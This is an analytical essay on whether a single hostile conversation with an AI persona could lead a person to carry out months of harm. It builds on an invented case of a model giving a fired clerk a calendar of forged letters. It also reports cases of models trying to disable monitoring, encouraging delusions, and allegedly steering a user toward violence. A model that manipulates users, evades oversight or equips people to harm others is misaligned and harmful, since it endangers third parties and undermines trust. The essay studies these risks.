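# Can one hostile AI conversation lead a person to carry out lasting harm?

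## What the question is and why it arises

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies sell such models as assistants, and people use them to write, program, get advice and often just talk. Much of the writing on AI safety is about whether a model could pick up a harmful aim in training and hide it across all its uses. A narrower possibility is that a model behaves well in nearly every conversation but turns hostile in one. How much damage this could do depends largely on what the person does afterwards.

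In an invented case, a hospital dismisses a payroll clerk, and that evening he complains about it to an AI model. For twenty minutes the replies are sympathetic and ordinary. Then he asks whether the AI resents being used too, and it begins replying as a different character, one that despises the hospital's managers. It lays out how he could ruin two of them with false complaints to a licensing board and forged letters to patients' families, and gives him a calendar for both. After an hour he saves the calendar and closes the chat. The next morning the same model politely helps him with a job application, as it helps everyone else that day, but he works through the calendar for five months.

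The hostility lasted an hour, and he never went back to that conversation. Could things really go that way, and if so, how often?

### How a model comes to have a second character

The clerk's evening is easiest to understand using an account of language models from researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe two stages of training, crediting the underlying idea to earlier writers. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents continue. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum quarrel, it has to represent what the people in it want, what they know and how they write. It thus becomes able to produce many characters, or personas. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that its side of a dialogue comes from one particular character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues liken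 the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They therefore talk freely about the Assistant's aims but are more cautious about the model's.

On this account, post-training leaves a probability distribution over possible Assistants rather than a single fixed one, and the text of the conversation is further evidence about which of them is speaking. If a prompt contains dozens of examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, the model becomes more likely to answer the next one, because the examples suggest that this assistant complies with any request. The clerk's case would work similarly. Once a transcript shows an AI starting to share a user's grievance, the most likely continuation may be for the AI to express more of it.

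A persona shift is a change, within a conversation, from the trained assistant character to another one. The shift does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Every other conversation starts from those same weights with its own text, so the clerk's conversation that evening does not affect anyone else's.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured such shifts in models' internal activity. They recorded this activity while three openly available models played 275 roles. It varied mainly along a line with the default Assistant and roles like consultant and reviewer at one end, and roles like ghost and bard at the other. They then tracked each model's position on that line during conversations of up to fifteen turns, with another AI playing the user. Requests for help with code or prose barely changed the position. Therapy-like talks and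 philosophical talks about the AI's own nature moved all three models well away from the Assistant end, though nobody was trying to trick them. In a separate test, the further a role had moved a model from the Assistant, the more often the model answered a harmful question on the next turn (the correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52). Distance was not the only factor, since the "demon" role produced more harmful answers than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant.

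The users in these conversations were simulated and the models were fairly small, so the rates are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The direction of the effect is more useful, and there is related evidence from a second laboratory, OpenAI. It studied what happens when a model is trained on wrong answers in one narrow field, and found an internal pattern that it interprets as a misaligned persona. Strengthening the pattern made the model less aligned, and weakening it made the model more aligned.

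Whether a hostile character would last a whole hour is less clear. *Persistent Personas?*, *Persistent Personas?* (2025) in full citation, would suggest not:

 models that start out with an assigned persona follow harmful requests more often than plain ones at first, then refuse more and more as the dialogue goes on, drawing level with the plain model. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) collects several findings of the same sort, in which instructions lose their grip as a conversation grows and the model slides back to its defaults. The developer's own instructions can lose their grip too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model talking to itself drifted significantly within eight rounds.

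In all these results, recent text tends to outweigh whatever came at the start. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along their axis, while the model's earlier position mattered much less. A hostile persona therefore probably lasts only if the user keeps encouraging it, as the clerk does. If he had pasted in a spreadsheet and asked about a formula, the model might well have returned to the Assistant persona.

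All this assumes that the aims belong to the characters. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe views ranging from the model as an alien agent that uses personas for its own purposes to the model as something like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no goals. The alignment researcher Owain Evans, in a podcast summary by Qureshi, guesses that most sophisticated agency in models runs through personas. If Anyone Builds It's *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* disagrees and treats the machinery that selects the persona as the thing to worry about. To the extent that this dissenting view is right and the machinery has hostile drives of its own, the clerk's evening revealed something present in every conversation, and the effect of one hostile conversation is not a separate question.

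### Why a passing hostility looks like the smaller danger

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the more familiar worry that a model will perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model is dangerous because its goals extend beyond the "episode", roughly the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about results. Suppose no AI could seize power for at least six months. A model whose goals end with a shorter episode gains nothing by preparing for a takeover, and would even have reason to expose other AIs' preparations if that earned it reward. If its goals extend beyond the episode, however, it has reason to prepare and to behave well while it waits.

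A persona that exists for one conversation seems to belong with the first kind. It keeps no memory after the conversation ends. Other copies of the model have no information about it, so they cannot coordinate with it. It also has no later chance to act, so it cannot wait for a better moment.

Developers' risk assessments draw a similar line. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that its tests rule out dangerous coherent goals "with high but not perfect confidence". It makes no such claim about misbehaviour that appears only in particular contexts, and assumes that rare, undiscovered forms of it may exist, of which the clerk's conversation would be one. In a later report, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it expects such misbehaviour to spread poorly, because one copy would have to pass the triggering text or a complicated plan to others through channels that monitoring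 software or employees read. If the material reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably notice. Anthropic has since raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The comparison with Carlsmith's short-sighted models is loose, though, because he is classifying goals, and a goal can extend well beyond the life of whatever holds it. He makes a related point about training: a model rewarded only for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes could still come to want gold coins for all time. Similarly, a persona that lasts an hour can want a hospital's managers ruined by spring. A persona whose aims stopped at the end of the chat would have no motive to give the user a schedule to follow afterwards. If its aims extend further, it can achieve them only through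 the user.

Having no later chance to act could make an AI more dangerous as well as less. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that an AI whose aims concern only the current task or copy might be more willing to risk getting caught, because it cannot wait for a better moment.

### What a person can carry on

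The argument that a hostile model lacks the memory, coordination and opportunity to do lasting harm doesn't apply to the clerk, who remembers the evening, can bring in a friend, and has five months of opportunities.

Redwood Research answers a related objection, that models are "stateless" because they see only their current input. It replies that anything able to alter later inputs can carry misalignment from one copy to the next. That reply concerns AIs influencing other AIs. The problem is simpler with a human go-between, because no second copy of the model has to turn hostile. Anthropic mentions people in passing, when it lists ways a misaligned copy might spread its objectives. One is asking users to post on social media on its behalf, which Anthropic counts among the channels that somebody monitors. That is reasonable for a company watching its own staff use its own model, but nobody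 is monitoring the clerk while he forges letters at home.

A person might carry on the harm by any of three routes.

- Persuade: the conversation changes what the person believes or wants, or gets someone who already half agreed to act.
- Recruit: the person does a job for the persona, for pay or some other return, or because of a false story about what the job is for.
- Equip: the person leaves with a plan or dangerous knowledge that they lacked before.

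One case can easily combine several routes. The clerk was already angry before the conversation, and it both persuaded and equipped him. Recruitment is the hardest route to carry out in a single conversation, because the recruiter won't be there later to pay, check the work or answer questions, so the first briefing has to cover the whole job.

Anyone who carries out harm after the conversation is an accomplice. The clerk is a willing accomplice because he knows what the letters are for. If the persona had convinced him that the complaints were true and that he was exposing a real fraud, he would be an unwitting one, and the two managers would suffer about the same harm. The two cases could differ in how often they arise, because a willing accomplice has to accept the harm, while an unwitting one only has to believe the story.

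Sustained harm is harm that requires a person to act repeatedly or over a long period after the conversation has ended. The clerk's campaign is an example. A single attack after months of preparation also counts, because the person has to keep choosing it throughout that time. The definition excludes throwing a brick through a manager's window that same night, however frightening, and anything the model does with its own software tools while the chat is still open.

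### When one conversation ends

One conversation with an AI can span many sittings, because a chat thread can stay open for as long as the user likes. A thread may last ten minutes, or it may run for several weeks, with the user returning every evening and the earlier exchanges still included in the model's input.

A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take in at once. A long window lets a conversation go on for a long time with its beginning intact. When the window fills, software can condense the older material into a summary and carry on. Anthropic describes this happening in its coding tool, where one user session can outgrow the model's window and continue across several inputs. Memory features keep notes about a user and place them in new conversations, so a new conversation may start with information from an old one. A user can do something similar by saving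 a text that brings the persona back.

The most workable definition of one conversation is a single thread, including any summary that replaces its earlier parts. A new thread that opens with stored notes is then a second conversation, with some carry-over from the first. Carry-over is anything that outlasts a conversation, such as a belief, a commitment, a written plan or a skill.

The problem changes considerably when a conversation runs for weeks, because the persona then has a kind of memory and more chances to influence the user. It can ask how the first letter went and suggest a better second one. Carlsmith similarly concedes that short-sighted models are less reassuring the longer their episodes are. But a long thread also gives the persona more time to fade and the user more time to reconsider. The clerk's one-hour conversation is the harder test of whether a person will carry on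 alone.

### Hostility, compliance and flattery

A conversation is hostile when the model itself steers toward harm. If the clerk had arrived with his calendar already written and asked for help wording the forged letters, a model that helped would be complying. If he had called the managers monsters and the model had agreed with every word to please him, that would be flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. One way to tell these apart is by how the model responds when the user hesitates. If the clerk says he would rather let the plan go, a compliant model drops it, a flattering one praises his restraint, and a hostile one tells him he is being weak and brings up the calendar again.

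There is some evidence that these are also separate tendencies inside the model. Marks and colleagues cite research that found distinct internal directions for "evil" and "sycophancy", and strengthening either one produced the corresponding behaviour. Anthropic also reports separately on whether Claude Opus 4.6 takes harmful actions independently, cooperates with harmful users, and flatters. The model did fairly well on all of these overall, but it showed a serious failure of compliance in tests where it operated a computer through the screen, sometimes knowingly giving users small amounts of help toward chemical weapons.

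The distinction affects how to read the experiments on personas. Lu and colleagues found that prompts telling a model to play a harmful role drew out harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with under 5% when the same questions were asked plainly. Those figures mostly measure compliance, since the user had asked for the harmful role. They also observed that some conversations go wrong without anyone asking for it, which is more relevant to the clerk. In one example, a model talking with a simulated user in distress drifted over many turns until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Even there, it is hard to tell from the outside whether the model was steering the user or following him in a direction he was already going.

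## The case that a person can carry on what one conversation began

The argument that the clerk's five months could happen has four premises. It doesn't require the model to have remembered him, waited for an opportunity or done anything outside the chat.

1. A model can contribute to harm without carrying it out, because its words can lead a person to do so.
2. Some products of a conversation outlast it.
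3. A person supplies what the model lacks once the chat has closed: memory, a body, money, legal standing and time.
4. Very many people use these models, so the harm needs only a few of them.

The first three premises establish only that one hostile conversation can lead to sustained harm. They are hard to deny, and would also hold for a single conversation with a stranger. Premise 4 predicts that this will happen, but "a few" could mean anything from one person a day to one a century.

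### What a person adds

Premise 1 answers an old objection to worrying about AI. *Memetic Judo #2*, a guide to arguing with people who hold it, gives the usual version, which is that an AI without robot bodies has very limited ways of affecting the real world. The usual reply is that an AI can act through people. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* retells a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, in which an AI orders custom DNA from laboratories by email and then needs one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into helping. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines an AI backing several human proxies as they take over a country, though its author expects an AI would find quicker ways.

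In those schemes, the AI has to find suitable people and presumably keep them involved until the scheme ends. The persona the clerk talked to did neither. The clerk came to it on his own, already angry, and he had advantages that no chat program has. As a former employee, he can sign a complaint that a licensing board will probably read. He remembers which families were unhappy last year. He can buy stamps, take a day off and talk his way out of an awkward phone call.

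Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also doubts that an AI's lack of a body offers much protection. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, covered by Fortune (2026), he notes that people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met. He is discussing a takeover by AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates, which is very different from the case of one resentful clerk, but in both cases an AI without a body could act through people.

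### What stays with the person

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what people take away from conversations with an AI. The researchers searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, using a tool that summarises patterns across chats while protecting users' privacy. Most of the patterns they describe involve flattery, or users handing over their decisions, rather than a hostile model.

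A belief is the most flexible thing a person can take from a conversation. If the clerk leaves convinced that the managers falsify patient records, he can invent accusations that the persona never suggested, and he will probably take odd looks in the car park as confirmation. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and then acted on them in the real world. But other people can challenge a belief, and a former colleague might talk him out of it in ten minutes.

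A commitment, whether a promise or a first step, can keep a person going on days when the anger has gone. Once someone has sent a false complaint, an investigator may call with questions, and the easiest way to protect the lie is to forge evidence for it. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that reflect the distortion, so the effects compound. They did not measure this.

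A written plan saves the clerk from thinking. He can neglect the calendar for three weeks, open it again and find that the next letter is due on Tuesday. But the plan can't adapt. If the board asks for a sworn statement that the calendar doesn't cover, he has to improvise or give up.

The Claude data on plans support the argument less than they first seem to. In one pattern, the model wrote romantic messages word for word, with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them almost unchanged. But these users came back for each new message, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and did not learn to write their own. They followed the plan closely while the model kept extending it, but might have managed badly alone. Other users regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me", and people who feel that way may not send another.

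Know-how doesn't depend on loyalty to the persona. If the clerk has learned to copy a letterhead convincingly, he will still know how after he has lost both the belief and the calendar. He could use that skill years later against somebody the persona never mentioned, though he would need another reason to.

He could also save a text that brings the persona back. Adele Lopez describes this practice in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), after informally searching hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps more, for users attached to mystical AI characters. Most of these characters first appeared on ChatGPT. Users shared "seeds", short prompts meant to call up such a character, and "spores", files meant to restore a particular one, sometimes on another company's model. When Lopez tried a few seeds, they produced the right sort of character about half the time. With a spore, the clerk could bring his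 adviser back in March. That would be a second conversation, but he could start it whenever he liked.

Many of these users also ran projects for their personas, such as websites, manifestos and campaigns for AI rights, and Lopez judged that most had not been the sort of people to start such things. This is some evidence that a persona can get a person to work on its behalf. However, the users were in constant contact with their personas, and some users may have been driving the projects themselves.

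### Why the persona needs no long-term goal

The persona may not have cared about what would happen in spring, although the calendar looks like evidence that it did. A character that only wants to hurt the managers tonight can do so only by giving the clerk something to use. Licensing boards take months to handle a complaint whatever anyone's motives are, so the delay doesn't require the character to be patient.

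The model might even write the calendar just because a calendar is what comes next in this kind of story. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who draws on familiar plots, such as the rejected lover or the rogue AI. They use a game of twenty questions to show that a model can answer consistently without having decided anything in advance. If a user asks it to think of an object, it does not settle on one but gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user makes it redo the final reveal, it may name something else. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model with hidden notes could write an object down and stick to it. But a persona without such notes could still produce a dated list of letters to send.

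Carlsmith's short-sighted models are less reassuring here, because the clerk does the waiting instead of the model. A plan with no real intention behind it could still be poorly made, with dramatic touches that get him caught.

### Whether it matters that the model is playing a part

Explaining an AI's alarming behaviour as role-play doesn't change the outcome, though people often dismiss the behaviour on that ground. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in 2024 that OpenAI's o1 model sometimes tried to switch off a monitoring system. The testers had told it that nothing mattered except its goal, so critics replied that it had only acted the part it was given. But if everything a model writes is a performance, its harmful replies are performances too, and users will go on giving models cues to play a villain. Shanahan and colleagues come close to this view when they write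 that, once role-play affects the world through the user or through tools like email, the line between playing at acting for oneself and really doing so begins to look "a little moot".

The argument is stronger when the AI has a human accomplice than when it acts alone. A model that announces an attack on a power station has done nothing until it uses a tool, and it may not mean what it says. When a human accomplice, such as a clerk, carries out the harm, the model contributes only words, and the accomplice reads the same words whether or not the model means them.

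It matters whether the clerk himself thinks it is a game. Someone who asks for a revenge story, and knows it is one, will normally not act on it. But one side of a chat can be treating it as fiction while the other is not. The New Republic reports that when a Florida family sued Google, alleging that its Gemini model had directed their son toward a mass attack and then suicide, Google said the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play.

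AI safety researchers also disagree about how dangerous a played character could become. Some point out that a persona may have an aim that is easier to achieve with power, which gives it a reason to evade oversight. Others reply that a model imitating villains from human writing is probably limited to roughly human cunning, and that a system working hard toward bad ends would do better to pretend to be perfectly well behaved. The limit is uncertain, since assistants already know things that no character in their training text knew. Even if it could prevent a takeover of the world, human cunning is enough to ruin two hospital managers. A persona that aims to ruin them has reason to seek power on a very small scale, by telling the clerk to keep his old password, say nothing to his wife and win over a friend in the records office.

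### Why a few people could be enough

In his essay, Amodei says his greatest worry about people misusing AI for destruction is biological weapons. He observes that people with the skill to cause mass death seldom want to, while those who want to seldom have the skill. An AI that obeys a malicious but otherwise ordinary person and walks them through the steps would supply the missing skill. A hostile persona could instead give a motive to someone who already has the skill or the access.

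Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection, that people with access to such help may not use it. Even with an AI to guide them, most disturbed people may lack the patience for a process that takes months. He thinks this is flimsy protection, because ideologically motivated terrorists can be very patient and the wish to kill on that scale only has to arise once. His reply is strongest for catastrophes, where a single case would be terrible. For harms the size of the clerk's, one case in a decade would hardly justify the concern, so the number of accomplices matters much more.

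Multiplying the share of conversations that turn hostile by the share of people who might act would be the wrong way to estimate that number, because the two are related. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations moved models away from the Assistant persona, and people in distress are the ones who have those conversations. In the Claude data, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. Conversations with stronger signs of this and related risk factors mostly had more potential for distortion and more evidence that it had happened. Users also gave a thumbs-up to potentially distorting conversations more often than to others, which makes them less likely to report one.

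Severe cases were still rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But ChatGPT alone handles more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to an OpenAI figure that The New Republic cites, so even very rare kinds of conversation occur regularly. These rates measure flattery and dependence much more than hostility, though, and we can't use them to estimate the number of accomplices.

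### What a conversation adds to a book

At a public library, the clerk could have learned how licensing complaints work, and he could have got the idea of revenge from plenty of novels. If a book would have led him to do the same things, the model made no difference.

Unlike a book, the persona can tailor its advice to him. A guide to complaints describes them in general, so the reader has to work out which board covers these two managers and what a former payroll clerk could plausibly have seen. The persona can work these out from what he has told it. A reader who balks at forging a letter to a grieving family puts the book down, but the persona can respond to his hesitation by calling him weak or suggesting he start with something milder.

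People mostly choose a violent manifesto because they already want something of the kind, while a persona shift can also happen to someone who came for other reasons. The man in the Florida lawsuit began with travel planning and help with writing. The New Republic argues from his case that chatbots can start a person toward violence as well as assist someone already planning it. It quotes a December 2025 report by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, that AI can aid radicalisation through interactive, humanlike personas as well as through content. This identifies a possible mechanism but does not show how strong it is, and the details of the Florida case rest largely on the family's lawsuit.

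However, some of the advantages of AI advice over a book depend on having more than one conversation. Amodei compares the help he fears to technical support, in which an expert helps a novice fix each problem as it comes up, and he expects this would take weeks or months in biology. The clerk's single conversation ends before anything goes wrong, so the persona can't help with later problems. *Artificial Influence* (2023) likewise predicts that AI will become more persuasive as it forms ongoing relationships with users.

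*Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that friends and partners probably influence people far more than strangers do. Personal attention is expensive, so an AI that can give everyone hours of it might remove the main limit on persuasion. But the essay also argues, on evolutionary grounds, that short contact with someone untrusted should not easily change important actions. An hour with a chatbot falls between these cases, because it provides far more personal attention than a pamphlet but far less than a friend.

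In other ways, a book or website has the advantage over a chat. A forum has other members who will ask a person next week whether he followed through. A famous author has an authority that a chatbot may lack. A chat may also be easier to detect than a library loan, because the company running the model can scan it. But when OpenAI's automated review flagged the messages of a future school shooter, the company decided not to alert the police. If the information is already public and simple to apply, a model may add only speed.

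### What would have to be true

The case therefore rests on several claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and most of them are about people rather than models.

- A single conversation changes what some people do, as well as what they say they think.
- Some people will do wrong because an AI urges, pays or deceives them.
- The influence lasts for weeks or months without further contact, or else a plan or a first step keeps the person going after it has faded.
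- Knowledge or a plan from one conversation gets some people past an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them, and that a book or website would not have removed.
- Hostile conversations reach such people often enough for the few who act to matter.

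## The case that people rarely follow through

Someone could accept everything about the clerk's evening, including the saved calendar, and still expect that he would never post a letter, because the campaign ends if he fails at any one of several steps. He has to agree to the plan and still agree a week later, when he has slept and perhaps has a job interview coming up. He needs a letterhead and the families' addresses. He has to overcome his fear of prosecution and any reluctance to write to people in mourning. He then has to avoid discovery for long enough to do damage, and think of an answer when the licensing board asks him something the calendar doesn't cover.

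This chain of six steps may be less reassuring than it looks. If half the people at each step went on to the next, about 1 in 64 would finish, but if nine in ten did, more than half would. The steps are also connected, since a man stubborn enough to stay angry for a week is probably stubborn enough to deal with the board. Arguing that people rarely follow through therefore requires evidence of how many drop out.

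### Intending and doing

People carry out their intentions about half the time, according to Sheeran and Webb's 2016 research review, *The Intention–Behavior Gap*. Intentions are still a good guide to behaviour. Across 422 studies, their average correlation with later behaviour was 0.53, and they predicted it better than attitudes or personality did. But a correlation doesn't show what happens when somebody sets out to change a person's intention, as the persona did. In experiments that tried this, a medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour, of 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another).

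Most of the gap comes from people who intend to act and then don't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". Some forget. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young adults forgot to do something they had intended only five seconds earlier, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. Others never make the preparations, put the task off until the chance has passed, or have second thoughts at the moment of acting. Among people who firmly intended to go to a psychotherapy appointment, those who worried about it were more likely to stay away, and the clerk has more to worry about than they did.

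Much of this research is about exercise, diet, medication and other things that people think are good for them. Committing a crime can lead to prison, so probably well below half of the people who intend to commit one do so, though we can't tell from these studies how far below.

Some intentions are much more likely than others to lead to action, and the best sign of one that will is that it stays the same over time. Intentions based on a person's own beliefs also lead to action more often than those based on pressure from others. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, add that strong intentions resist attempts to change them and bias how people process information about the act. The clerk's anger at the managers is his own, which makes him more likely to go ahead. But he has been willing to forge letters for only an hour, and some of that willingness may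 come from a persona that called him weak for hesitating.

The calendar is a bigger problem for the view that people rarely follow through. People are more likely to carry out an intention if they decide in advance what they will do at a particular moment or obstacle ("if it is Tuesday, I will post the second letter"). Across 94 studies, such if-then plans improved results by 0.65 standard deviations over an intention alone. Prompting people to track their progress also changed behaviour, by 0.40 standard deviations across 138 trials, and worked better when they kept a physical record. A calendar does some of both, since it names the days and lets him cross off each letter. The people in these studies were pursuing ordinary goals, and a calendar that somebody else wrote, for a crime, might help less, but the plan could still matter more than the arguments that persuaded him to accept it.

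### Holding an opinion and acting on it

The clerk might leave the chat thinking that the managers deserve whatever happens to them, but without intending to do anything to them. Research on terrorism suggests that very few people with extreme opinions act on them.

In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko describe two pyramids, one of opinion and one of action. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who think it justifies violence, to those who feel a personal duty to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from doing nothing, through legal activism and illegal acts, to attacks on civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone near the top of one may be at the bottom of the other.

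McCauley and Moskalenko's main example is jihadist terrorism. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which comes to about 50,000 adults in each country. Perhaps hundreds had taken any jihadist action. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. They point to similar gaps for suicide and homicide. About 45% of college students report suicidal thoughts, but only 5% ever attempt suicide. As many as 91% of students in one survey reported homicidal thoughts, and hardly anyone acts on those.

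The 99% is a rough figure for everyone who holds such opinions, and presumably few of them have ever had someone talk them through a plan. It is a baseline for judging the effect of a conversation, but it doesn't measure that effect. It is also compatible with Sheeran and Webb's figure of one half, because a person who tells a pollster that violence is sometimes justified hasn't committed to anything, while a person with an intention has already decided to act. The clerk's chance of following through therefore depends heavily on whether the chat left him with an opinion or an intention. It also depends on the act, because people carry out easy intentions more often than difficult ones, and a false complaint is much easier than a bombing.

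Other people often help to turn opinion into action. McCauley and Moskalenko describe Sageman's research on 172 participants in jihad against the West, whose family and friends were key to how they became involved. They also cite Hafez's finding that the great majority of foreign fighters who went to Iraq travelled in small groups. A group can praise members who go on and shame those who drop out. The clerk has no such group after he closes the chat, and most of the people he knows would presumably be appalled. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) calls for more attention to what people believe the public thinks, since this can encourage or discourage violence. An hour of a persona's approval may do little to outweigh the disapproval the clerk would expect from other people.

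McCauley and Moskalenko accept that lone attackers may be a rare exception to their model. One type resembles school attackers and assassins, who tend to plan carefully and to have a grievance, few social ties, mental health problems, especially depression, and experience with weapons outside the military. The other type is socially connected and even idealistic. Clayton Waagner, who twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, turned to action while holding his stillborn granddaughter. One intense experience was apparently enough to start him acting without a group, but few people are likely to have a comparable experience while talking to a chatbot.

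### When the plan goes wrong

Suppose the clerk does send the first complaint, and the board asks for a sworn statement. The persona that wrote the calendar is no longer there to advise him. Even if a memory feature kept some record of the evening, a new conversation would normally start with the ordinary Assistant. If he told it what he was doing, it would probably urge him to stop.

People who keep going back to the same persona are in a different position. One AI safety researcher describes users whom ChatGPT's GPT-4o model had drawn into delusions. When others begged such a user to sleep more than four hours a night, the model gave the user reasons to ignore them. The account rests on anecdotes and at least one case the researcher observed directly, but it suggests that a persona keeps some of its influence by answering whoever argues against it. After a single conversation, the persona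 won't be there to answer the clerk's wife if she finds the calendar in March.

However, he has mainly lost the persona's encouragement, because he can still get similar help elsewhere. He can ask an ordinary assistant how to format a sworn statement, or how long a licensing board usually takes, without saying why, and it would have little reason to refuse. Obstacles don't always make people give up, either. Sheeran and Webb note that people often persist with a hopeless course of action because stopping would hurt their self-image or mean answering for the failure, and that intending to stop isn't enough. Someone who has already signed a false complaint has an unusually strong reason not to admit the mistake.

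### How good a plan a persona could make

The calendar might also be bad. Researchers disagree about whether a model playing a villain is limited to human cunning, and they gave their reasons in an online exchange about models that sabotage research.

The sceptic in that exchange thought misaligned personas were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because training has not optimised a villain's habits of thought for gaining power. Such a persona also tends to show every bad trait at once, which is poor strategy.

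A second researcher took this argument seriously and added another reason to doubt that future AIs will behave like personas. Advanced AIs may be in situations unlike any human's, such as directly running infrastructure spread over many places, and picturing the Assistant as a human-like character would then make little sense. But this researcher thought neither argument was decisive. When an assistant knows something no human character knows, such as the exact format for sending commands to software tools, the model seems to infer that the Assistant has this knowledge, and the Assistant remains much like a person in other ways. If so, a model can become more capable without becoming less like a character.

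The participants also disagreed about how models have changed as they have improved. The sceptic pointed out that the exact wording of a prompt matters much less than it used to, and took this as a sign that further training weakens personas. A third participant thought that models now respond to prompts in a more human way, and argued that most of a model's capacity to pursue goals comes from having learned to predict people who pursue them, and that later training builds on this.

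In the clerk's case, the sceptic's most relevant point is that villains tend to show every bad trait. A villainous AI persona might have him send lurid threats, even though a dull, believable complaint would do more damage.

It is unclear how much a villainous character would spoil the planning, though. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay that doubts whether friendly personas can keep far more capable AIs safe, gives a simple picture of reasoning in which a model drafts several answers, compares them and picks the best. The character can affect which answers come up and which one the model picks, but has little to do with the rest of the process. In the essay's example, a baby is in the way of a robot making coffee, and a friendly character either doesn't think of kicking the baby aside or rejects the idea. By the same logic, a hostile persona might plan as competently as the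 Assistant but choose worse things. The essay also argues that models have no superintelligent character to imitate, so nobody can be sure how a persona would develop at that level. A commenter replied that the motives and quirks that training has strengthened would mostly persist, which would apply to bad traits as well as good ones.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, in *1a3orn's shortform*, doubts that making AIs more capable will automatically make them coherent. 1a3orn defines a coherent agent, roughly, as one that has no conflicting drives and acts for the same purposes at all times. An incoherent persona might tell the clerk to stay anonymous in March and to sign his name in April. One reader replied that extremely effective but incoherent behaviour could be more dangerous than coherent behaviour with slightly wrong aims. The clerk's case also requires less coherence than a long scheme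 by an AI would, because the persona only has to stay consistent while it writes the calendar.

The researcher who described the GPT-4o cases thought the model's preferences mostly concerned the current conversation. One person it had drawn into delusions managed a $2 billion investment fund, but GPT-4o never tried to persuade him to spend his own money paying other vulnerable people to talk to it, as a model with wider ambitions might have. The researcher also suspected that a model that appears to scheme may be playing the part of a scheming AI, and would then notice only the opportunities such characters usually have.

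A commenter also predicted that a role-played schemer would try to preserve only the current character and would not coordinate with other copies of the same model. One copy might attempt blackmail while another tried to be honest. If so, personas are unlikely to organise a campaign in which hundreds of users each carry out a small part. This is little help to the clerk's managers, because his plan involves only one copy and one user.

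### People already inclined to harm

A more moderate view is that hostile conversations are dangerous only for people who already wanted to harm someone. On this view the AI adds little, because an even-tempered person would have closed the chat and a vengeful one would have found another way to take revenge. If AI mainly prompts people to act on views they already hold, as some persuasion experiments suggest, this view may be right about who is at risk.

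The added effect need not be small. On McCauley and Moskalenko's figures, nearly everyone with an extreme opinion does nothing about it, so something else must explain why a few people act. One of their cases is Humam al-Balawi, who posted violent jihadist messages online for months. He did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan, and he later carried out a suicide bombing at a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan. He had always been inclined to violence but had lacked a way to reach a target. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people with radical opinions act.

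A conversation can provide some of the means. The clerk got a method and a set of dates from his, and he already knew the hospital well enough to use them. A conversation is much less able to provide opportunity. Jordanian intelligence could move al-Balawi to another country, which a chatbot can't do.

McCauley and Moskalenko also review a comparison by Bartlett, Birdwell and King of 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 radicals who had not turned to violence. Both groups felt somewhat excluded from society, distrusted the government and hated its foreign policy. The terrorists had a greater loathing of Western culture and a shallower understanding of Islam, so the difference was partly in their beliefs. But they had often also belonged to groups with strong peer pressure and a code of honour that gave them status for violence. A conversation with an AI persona can provide an hour of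 admiration, but that is a poor substitute for a group of friends.

Whether an added effect counts as small also depends on the comparison. Suppose 1,000 people share the clerk's grievance and his wish for revenge, and ten of them would act anyway. If hostile conversations led five more to act, they would change the behavior of only one person in 200 but increase the number of revenge campaigns by half.

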